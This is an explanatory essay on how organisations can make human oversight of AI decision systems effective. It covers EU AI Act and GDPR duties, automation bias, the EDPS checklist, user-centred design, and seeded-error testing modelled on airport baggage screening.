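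Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It doesn't mention time or workload, though "support" could reasonably include both. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. Any deployer must also tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

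Under Article 86, an affected person can also ask the deployer to explain a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects and that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give her a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. For the rent applicant, it might read: "The system calculated your income as £1,900 a month from tax records and recommended refusal. A caseworker compared this with your payslips and agreed." The office can honestly write the second sentence only if it knows what the caseworker did, which is another reason to record it.

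artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* dates this right from 2 August 2026. That was also the original date for most high-risk duties, so anyone who wants to rely on it should check the amended text.

### Who is responsible for automation bias?

The EDPS bases much of its analysis on the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an overseer: causal power, knowledge, self-control and the right intentions. Article 14 covers the first two fairly well, causal power through the override and the stop control, and knowledge through its clauses on limits and interpretation. It does less for self-control, because it only requires the operator to remain aware of automation bias. A caseworker who knows that people trust computers too much may still accept the fortieth recommendation of the afternoon without reading it.

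Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't cover the overseer's intentions, which depend heavily on the employer. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and produced debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, they had the power and understanding to overrule the system in theory, but many processed notices without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

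Poland's public employment service had a similar problem with a system that sorted job seekers into three groups to determine how much help they got. Advisers could change a job seeker's group, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. An inspector who looked only at the software would have found a working override and missed these obstacles.

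In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier point out that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls on the provider, although the bias also has causes in the design of the system and the setting where people use it. They question whether the Act should require awareness at all when it could regulate the risk of bias directly, and they think a duty about what someone is aware of would be difficult to enforce.

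Their criticism is persuasive, although deployers also have duties. The provider controls the screen's design but can't stop the housing office from giving each caseworker 80 applications a day. Article 26 obliges the office to train and support its staff but doesn't mention automation bias. If caseworkers start accepting everything, the provider can say it gave a warning, and the office can say it provided training.

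Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to the state of research on automation bias. In earlier work that the EDPS summarises, Laux suggested building distrust of overseers into institutions, for instance by rotating them, involving several people in decisions, and publishing the results of their performance tests. Of these measures, publishing test results would do the most to fill the gap in Article 14, because the results would show whether oversight was effective.

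### Dates, standards and guidance

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. An independent guide to the amendment, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as decisions on public benefits
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products

Late standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows the European standards written for the Act can presume that it meets the corresponding requirements. This matters for Article 14 because a standard could turn "effectively overseen" into specific tests. The amendment, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, June 2026), says that the late standards, together with delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies, made compliance more burdensome than expected.

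The Commission has also issued draft guidelines. *Next stop on the digital omnibus* (2026), by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes two sets, one on which systems count as high-risk and one on a separate group of transparency duties. Neither covers Article 14. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14. It can help a provider prepare, but a national guideline doesn't have the legal effect of a European standard.

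The amendment also weakened a general duty to educate staff about AI. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy", and now they must take measures to support it. An office could meet this duty by running a course, even if staff learned little from it. Article 26 is stricter for people who oversee a high-risk system, who must have the necessary competence.

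The AI Office, part of the European Commission, will inspect some systems. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it alone supervises providers that build a system on their own general-purpose AI model, with exceptions that include law enforcement and the courts. It can order companies to explain their systems and give it access to them, so it could test a stop button itself instead of relying on a written description.

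### When a human signature doesn't count

Under data-protection law, it matters whether a human was really involved in a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are allowed only when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

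Under guidelines that EU data-protection authorities revised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" on every case. A decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies the automatic result without any real influence on it. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

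If a housing office gives a caseworker 20 seconds per application and no access to the payslips, she can't influence the result except by guessing. Her click to confirm the software's decision adds nothing, so the law treats the applicant as if the software had decided alone.

Human involvement also has to come at the right point. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score calculated by a German agency can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. Having a bank employee at the end of the process doesn't necessarily change that.

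The EDPS reaches a similar conclusion about how operators behave, though it states that its analysis offers no legal interpretation. If an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. The EDPS therefore suggests that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should oversee the system as if it acted alone.

A high rate of agreement with a tool doesn't show whether its users thought about each case. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. To tell whether the officers had thought about them, an auditor would want to know how long they spent on each case, what they looked at, whether they had better information in the other 5%, and what happened to officers who disagreed.

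The AI Act requires oversight of a high-risk system whether the system decides or only advises. The GDPR instead attaches consequences to a lack of oversight, because a decision the office believed a person had made may count as automated, and the office may have had no legal basis to automate it.

### The EDPS checklist

In May 2026, the EDPS turned its analysis into a self-assessment tool, *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. It is meant for EU institutions, but others, such as a city's housing office, can use it too. The checklist doesn't determine when the law requires human oversight. The EDPS also says it is not a formal compliance test, so an institution could satisfy every item and still break the law.

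Its items are much more concrete than Article 14. Several would give the housing office something to measure or inspect, although each result should be interpreted carefully.

| Item | What the office could learn | How the result could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override controls are easy to reach | Whether rejecting a recommendation takes more effort than accepting it | Managers may discourage people from using them |
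| Usability and accessibility tests with representative operators | Whether ordinary caseworkers can find the evidence and change a decision | People may find a tool easy to use and still miss its errors |
| Average reaction time | Whether caseworkers can respond before a decision takes effect | A fast average may mean that they aren't reading |
| A maximum workload per shift | Whether each application can get enough attention | The office may set the maximum far too high |
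| Authority to halt the whole system without reprisal | Who has used it, and what happened to them afterwards | If nobody has used it, there may have been no need, or nobody may have dared |
| A record and analysis of all overrides | Which recommendations people reject, and why | It leaves out the errors that nobody noticed |

For the periods between real errors, the checklist also recommends rotating operators across tasks, periodically testing their decisions without the system, and introducing simulated anomalies, a kind of seeded error. When the system changes, the organisation should reassess how people oversee it, because the operators' training may be out of date. A more accurate system can make a previously useful reviewer harmful, so even a welcome upgrade should trigger a new assessment.

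Some of the checklist's items go further than the evidence supports. It calls for confidence scores beside the system's outputs, but displaying confidence made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The checklist also lists override frequency as a possible performance indicator, which would tempt managers to set a target that caseworkers could meet by rejecting good recommendations. The other suggested indicator, the rate at which people detect errors, is harder to measure but much more useful.

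The EDPS also warns against relying on oversight to make up for a poor system. If a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, it "should not be placed into production" until the organisation has properly dealt with the risks. The Joint Research Centre's experiment, which the EDPS cites, supports this warning, because the recruiters and lenders who took part did not reliably correct a biased system.

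The warning makes it harder to justify a system by the number of errors its reviewers catch. The caseworker using the system that was wrong 20% of the time replaced about one recommendation in ten. Her corrections helped, but the office still got about one decision in seven wrong, and by the EDPS's standard it should probably not have been using that system. But the EDPS gives no number for "frequent", and the office would have to check a sample of overrides before concluding that the software was at fault.

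### Agents outside the high-risk list

The AI Act's oversight rules were written for systems with a defined purpose, such as ranking job applicants. A general agent that deletes files or sends email can do serious damage without falling under any of the uses listed in the Act. Article 14 would then not apply to the agent's approval prompts, even if the AI Office supervised the company that made it.

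In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can do and to define checkpoints where a person must approve its actions, especially high-stakes or irreversible ones. It also advises them to audit regularly whether human oversight is still working, since people may come to trust an agent too much.

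The framework is more useful to the purchasing employee than Article 14. Her employer would have to identify emailing an attachment to an outside address as a checkpoint, because the email can't be recalled. The framework is voluntary, however, so an employer that skipped the checkpoint would face no penalty under it. The housing office will have less specific rules, but authorities can fine it for breaking them.

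## How should a tool be designed and tested with its users?

The AI Act lists what the housing office's tool must let a caseworker do, and the EDPS checklist adds things to measure, but neither describes how to arrive at a good design. The standard process is in ISO 9241-210, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), which ISO confirmed as current in 2025. The process has four activities.

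| Activity | What the team produces | For the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Study the context of use | Profiles of the users and accounts of how they work now | Caseworkers decide 30 applications a day and keep payslips open in a second program |
| State the requirements | A list of what the users need | A caseworker can see whose tax record the system used without leaving the page |
| Build | Sketches, then working prototypes | A paper version of the screen, then one that runs on old applications |
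| Evaluate | Reports from tests, surveys and the field | Several caseworkers overlook a date of birth that doesn't match |

The team then repeats any activities the evaluation has called into question. If caseworkers overlook the date of birth because the type is small, a new sketch may be enough. If they overlook it because they assume another department has checked the applicant's identity, the team has misunderstood how the office works and has to study it again. ISO expects teams to repeat activities in this way, because many needs emerge only when people react to a proposed design.

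The standard doesn't cover methods or safety in detail. It defines usability as how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily specified users can achieve specified goals, so a tool's usability depends on the goal chosen. If the goal is to decide 30 applications a day, a screen that makes wrong recommendations easy to accept will do well. For an oversight tool, the goal should be to correct the wrong recommendations and leave the right ones alone.

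### People who never see the screen

ISO's definition of a user covers people who operate a system, use its output or maintain it. That includes the caseworker and the clerk who pays the rent support. An applicant who only receives a letter is a borderline case, and the purchasing employee's colleagues, whose salaries are on the second sheet, are not covered.

ISO counts everyone a system could affect, even indirectly, as a stakeholder, and it wants designers to identify them all. It prefers the term "human-centred" to "user-centred" partly to include these people. But its principles on involvement and evaluation focus on users, so a team could list applicants as stakeholders without ever speaking to them.

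Herrmann wants indirectly affected people to be able to shape an AI system's outcomes or even veto them. A veto makes sense for the colleagues, who could reasonably block the release of their salaries. An applicant can hardly veto a refusal of public money, but she can help the office learn which mistakes do the most harm. A two-week delay may seem minor to a caseworker but not to a tenant facing eviction. The office can then require, for example, that urgent cases go to the top of the list, and can include such cases in its tests.

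### What twelve graders wanted

For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 12 people with grading experience, six in computer science and six in psychology. The participants worked in groups of three over two sessions of two hours each. In the first, they had 20 minutes to check the marks an OpenAI model had given to 82 test answers, and then discussed what they had needed. In the second, each group made a paper model of its ideal screen.

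Most participants began by regrading every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless or bored. The set-up may partly explain this, since 82 answers in 20 minutes leaves less than 15 seconds for each. Participants later thought of more selective approaches, such as checking very high and very low marks, or students just below the pass mark.

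Faas and colleagues combined these experiences with SMART, a model from work psychology that describes five characteristics of a good job, to produce 12 considerations for designers.

| Work should be | Considerations | An idea from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety of skills; a meaningful contribution | A separate area for borderline students |
| Possible to master | Understanding the AI; understanding one's role; feedback | Statistics that show how a change to the grading scheme affects everyone's marks |
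| Autonomous | Choice of timing; choice of method | Ways to sort answers and save some for later |
| Relational | Relationships with colleagues, with affected people and with the AI | A board for sharing odd answers with other graders |
| Tolerable | A manageable load; no conflict between roles | No "accept" button for each answer |

Two groups left out the "accept" button because deciding on every answer drew them back into grading. Leaving it out makes sense for exam marks, but it wouldn't suit the housing office, because if caseworkers looked at only some applications, the law might treat the rest as decided solely by software.

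The participants were 20 to 32 years old, had hardly ever used AI for grading, and did the task only briefly. Faas and colleagues offer the considerations as points for reflection and have not tested whether applying them improves oversight or even satisfaction.

### Satisfying work and independent judgement

A more satisfying way to check answers isn't necessarily a better one. Some participants suggested choosing the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, which would leave the AI's errors in duller answers unchecked. One participant looked for students whom the AI had marked too harshly and felt good about helping them. Another checked answers with full marks and felt bad about taking points away. A tool designed around these feelings would lead users to find harsh marks and miss generous ones.

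The conflict is clearest in how people wanted to relate to the AI. One group gave it a human-like name and appearance, and another designed a penguin that danced or smiled at good student answers. Participants wanted to share responsibility with the AI and discuss decisions with it as they would with a colleague. Faas and colleagues recognise that this might make the work more enjoyable but could also lead to bias, over-reliance and emotional attachment.

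The penguin would be a particular problem if it responded to the AI's marks, because the grader would see the AI's assessment before forming her own. The comfort of sharing responsibility with the system is also worrying, because an operator who feels that the system carries half the blame has less reason to question it.

Designers can meet some of the same needs in safer ways. Caseworkers could discuss strange cases with each other, ideally after each has recorded her own view. They could also see what happened to applicants whose decisions they corrected. If a team still wants a friendly character on the screen, it should test versions with and without the character and count the errors that people miss in each.

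### What surveys and inspections miss

Usability teams commonly ask users how satisfied they are, or ask experts to check a design against a list such as Nielsen's heuristics. Both methods take little effort and are worth doing, but neither can measure how many errors operators catch.

| Method | What it can find | What it can't find |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction survey | Confusing words, tiring layouts, controls that people dislike | Errors that the operator never noticed |
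| Expert inspection | A hidden stop button, a score without an explanation, a missing undo | Whether people still read the screen on their fiftieth case |
| Test with seeded errors | The share of known faults that people catch | Faults that nobody thought to include |
| Monitoring in use | Gradual changes, such as less time spent on each case | Whether a quick decision was careless or simply easy |

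Operators can't report mistakes they don't know they made. Some designs, like the new Magentic-UI interface, may even make operators more confident when they are wrong.

ISO distinguishes verification, which confirms that a product meets its specified requirements, from validation, which confirms that it works for its intended use. An inspector can verify that the override takes two clicks and reaches the payment system. To validate the override, the office needs evidence that caseworkers use it on the recommendations that should be overridden.

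### A test plan for one tool

Suppose the housing office's system uses the tax record of another person with the same name in about one application in 1,000, which can lead to a wrongful refusal. The office has 20 caseworkers and wants to know whether a new review screen would help them notice the error.

1. Before the test, write down which results would lead the office to keep, change or drop the new screen.
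2. Create the seeded errors. Staff invent applicants based on closed cases and attach a namesake's tax record to each. A second person checks that each case contains only the intended fault.
3. Choose ten caseworkers at random to use the new screen, while the other ten keep the old one. Mix two seeded cases into every 100 applications, in random order.
4. Count catches and wrong interventions together. Senior staff recheck every recommendation that a caseworker changed, along with some she accepted, without knowing which are which.
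5. Record how long each decision took, what evidence the caseworker opened, and how sure she was.
6. Compare both screens with no human review, to check that caseworkers correct more errors than they introduce.
7. Repeat the test with new errors after the caseworkers have used the screen for several weeks.

The office should then recalculate the results using the real error rate. For example, caseworkers might catch 60% of the seeded errors with the new screen and 40% with the old one, but wrongly change 35 of every 1,000 correct recommendations instead of 20. At the test's rate of 20 errors per 1,000 applications, caseworkers using the new screen would catch four more errors but make about 15 more wrong changes. In ordinary work, with one such error per 1,000 applications, they would catch only 0.2 more errors and still make about 15 more wrong changes, or about 75 for each extra error caught.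 The new screen might also help with other kinds of error, which this calculation leaves out.

### Why rare errors need seeding

If one application in 1,000 contains the fault, the office needs about 100,000 ordinary applications to observe 100 errors:

100 / 0.001 = 100,000

Twenty caseworkers who each decide 30 applications a day would take about eight months. Even then, the office wouldn't know which 100 applications contained the fault. To find the ones the caseworkers had missed, someone would have to recheck every application.

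With two seeded errors per 100 cases, 5,000 cases contain 100 errors. The office needs 100 errors for each of the two screens, or 10,000 cases in all, which takes about 17 working days. It would learn little from a smaller test. If caseworkers catch 60 of 100 errors, the 95% interval for the true catch rate runs from about 50% to 69%. If they catch 6 of 10, it runs from about 31% to 83%. Because each caseworker contributes several answers, the real uncertainty is somewhat greater.

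The seeded error rate is still 20 times the real one, which probably makes the caseworkers look better at catching errors than they are. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, cite research showing that people are more likely to miss a target when it is rare. A test in which a quarter of the cases were wrong would be even quicker to run, but its results would be less representative of normal work.

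Airports already test security officers during live work. Software adds stored images of bombs, guns and knives to the X-ray images of some passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4%, and records whether the officer notices. This measures performance and is also meant to keep officers alert by giving them more threats to find. If an office seeds errors only during a trial, its caseworkers may therefore do worse once the seeding stops.

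Seeded errors also have to look like real ones. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 officers search images from an airport where about one in six projected threats looked artificial. Officers found threats more easily when the threats lay at an odd angle to the other items. The effect was small, and the researchers estimate that without it the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. In the housing office, invented applicants might be recognisable because their incomes are always round numbers.

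The airport evidence suggests that seeded tests can measure detection skill. Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 officers over four years. Officers' scores on these predicted how well they did in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Nobody has shown the same for caseworkers, who have more to read and rarely learn whether they were right.

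### The first day and the eighth week

People change as they use a tool. They may learn its weak points or stop reading. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They recommend measuring four separate effects. The table shows these effects for the new screen, using invented results for the eighth week.

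| Caseworkers in the eighth week | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Have never used the new screen | 80% |
| Use it today for the first time | 88% |
| Have used it throughout | 83% |
| Used it until yesterday and have now lost it | 76% |

The immediate effect is the gain on first use, 88 − 80 = 8 points. The habituation effect is the change with longer use, 83 − 88 = −5 points. These add up to an overall effect of 3 points. The skilling effect, in the last row, is 76 − 80 = −4 points, which would mean that caseworkers had become worse at working without the screen.

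A single-session experiment can measure only something close to the immediate effect. Here it would show a gain of 8 points, although the office would get 3. It could also lead an office to reject a useful tool that takes a week to learn. This limitation applies to most of the interface experiments described so far, including those on the consent ledger and Magentic-UI.

To separate the effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial, which randomly assigns people to four groups. One group has the tool throughout, one never has it, one starts using it at staggered dates, and one begins with it and loses it at staggered dates. At each later stage, the researchers can compare all four rows of the table.

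A common alternative is to decide at random for each case whether the person gets help. This is efficient, but experience with the helped cases affects how the person treats the others, which can bias the result. In simulations where people came to rely too much on an algorithm, the double wedge needed at least 175 decision-makers to estimate the overall effect more accurately than this alternative when past use mattered a lot, and about 3,700 when it mattered little. But the double wedge can also measure habituation and skilling, which randomizing case by case can't do without further assumptions.

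Twenty caseworkers are too few for the full design, but the office could use its main idea. One group of ten would use the new screen for eight weeks while the other kept the old one, and in week nine they would swap. At the seeding rate above, each group would encounter only about 30 errors a week, so the office would notice only large changes.

Wang and Baiocchi support their proposal with theory and simulations, not a new field trial. They also assume that the algorithm stays the same and that participants don't influence one another. These assumptions may not hold, because an agent may get an update during a trial and caseworkers in one room will share tips. To address influence between participants, Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning whole sites to different schedules, which requires an organisation with many sites.

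### Seeding errors in live work

Seeding errors in live work saves time, because the caseworkers would have to decide the ordinary applications anyway. In the housing office's test, 200 invented cases at 16 minutes each would take about 53 hours, plus the time needed to create them. Real applicants wait a little longer as a result, so the office should pause the test when it has a backlog of urgent applications.

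If a reviewer misses a seeded error, it must never take effect. The tool has to intercept the decision before it reaches the payment system or produces a letter. When the tool oversees an AI agent, a test prompt might ask for approval to send the salary spreadsheet to an outsider, but clicking "Allow" must not send anything. Invented cases are safer than changes to real ones. If the office alters a real case, it has to restore the original and have someone review it again. Similarly, when an airport officer finds a projected image of a bomb, she has to examine the bag again without it.

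Operators should know that their work includes seeded errors, but not which cases contain them. The airport officers in the study by Buser and colleagues knew about the monitoring. Knowing about the tests may make people more careful than usual, but secret tests could make them trust the office less and be less willing to report real problems. A caseworker might also dismiss something alarming as another test, so she should treat every case as real until the tool marks it as a test. The tool should do this as soon as she has answered.

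### Who should see the scores?

A manager will probably want to know which caseworkers miss the most errors, but a handful of seeded cases is too few to tell. Buser and colleagues measure reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. They needed about 100 projected threats per officer to reach 0.7, the usual minimum for a first indication. For decisions with consequences for the person, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

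The number of cases needed for this follows from a standard formula, which fitted the airport data well. If a test has reliability *r*, one that is *k* times as long has

new reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If 100 seeded errors give a reliability of 0.7, it takes about 170 in total to reach 0.8 and 390 to reach 0.9. A caseworker with 30 applications a day would meet three seeded errors a week. She would need about eight months to reach 0.7 and two and a half years to reach 0.9, by which time the office would probably have changed the system. The reliability figures come from baggage screening, so they are only a rough guide for other work.

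The EU requires extra training for airport officers who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise officers for their scores. The housing office would be unwise to copy the penalties, because the airport score counts only hits, not false alarms. Caseworkers judged in the same way could protect their jobs by rejecting good recommendations, which would harm applicants.

Each caseworker should see her own results, including her wrong interventions, with an explanation of each error she missed. Designers and managers need the pooled results for each screen and type of error, because an error that most people miss usually indicates a problem with the tool. The office could publish the pooled figures, as Laux suggested, so that applicants can see how well it checks decisions about them.
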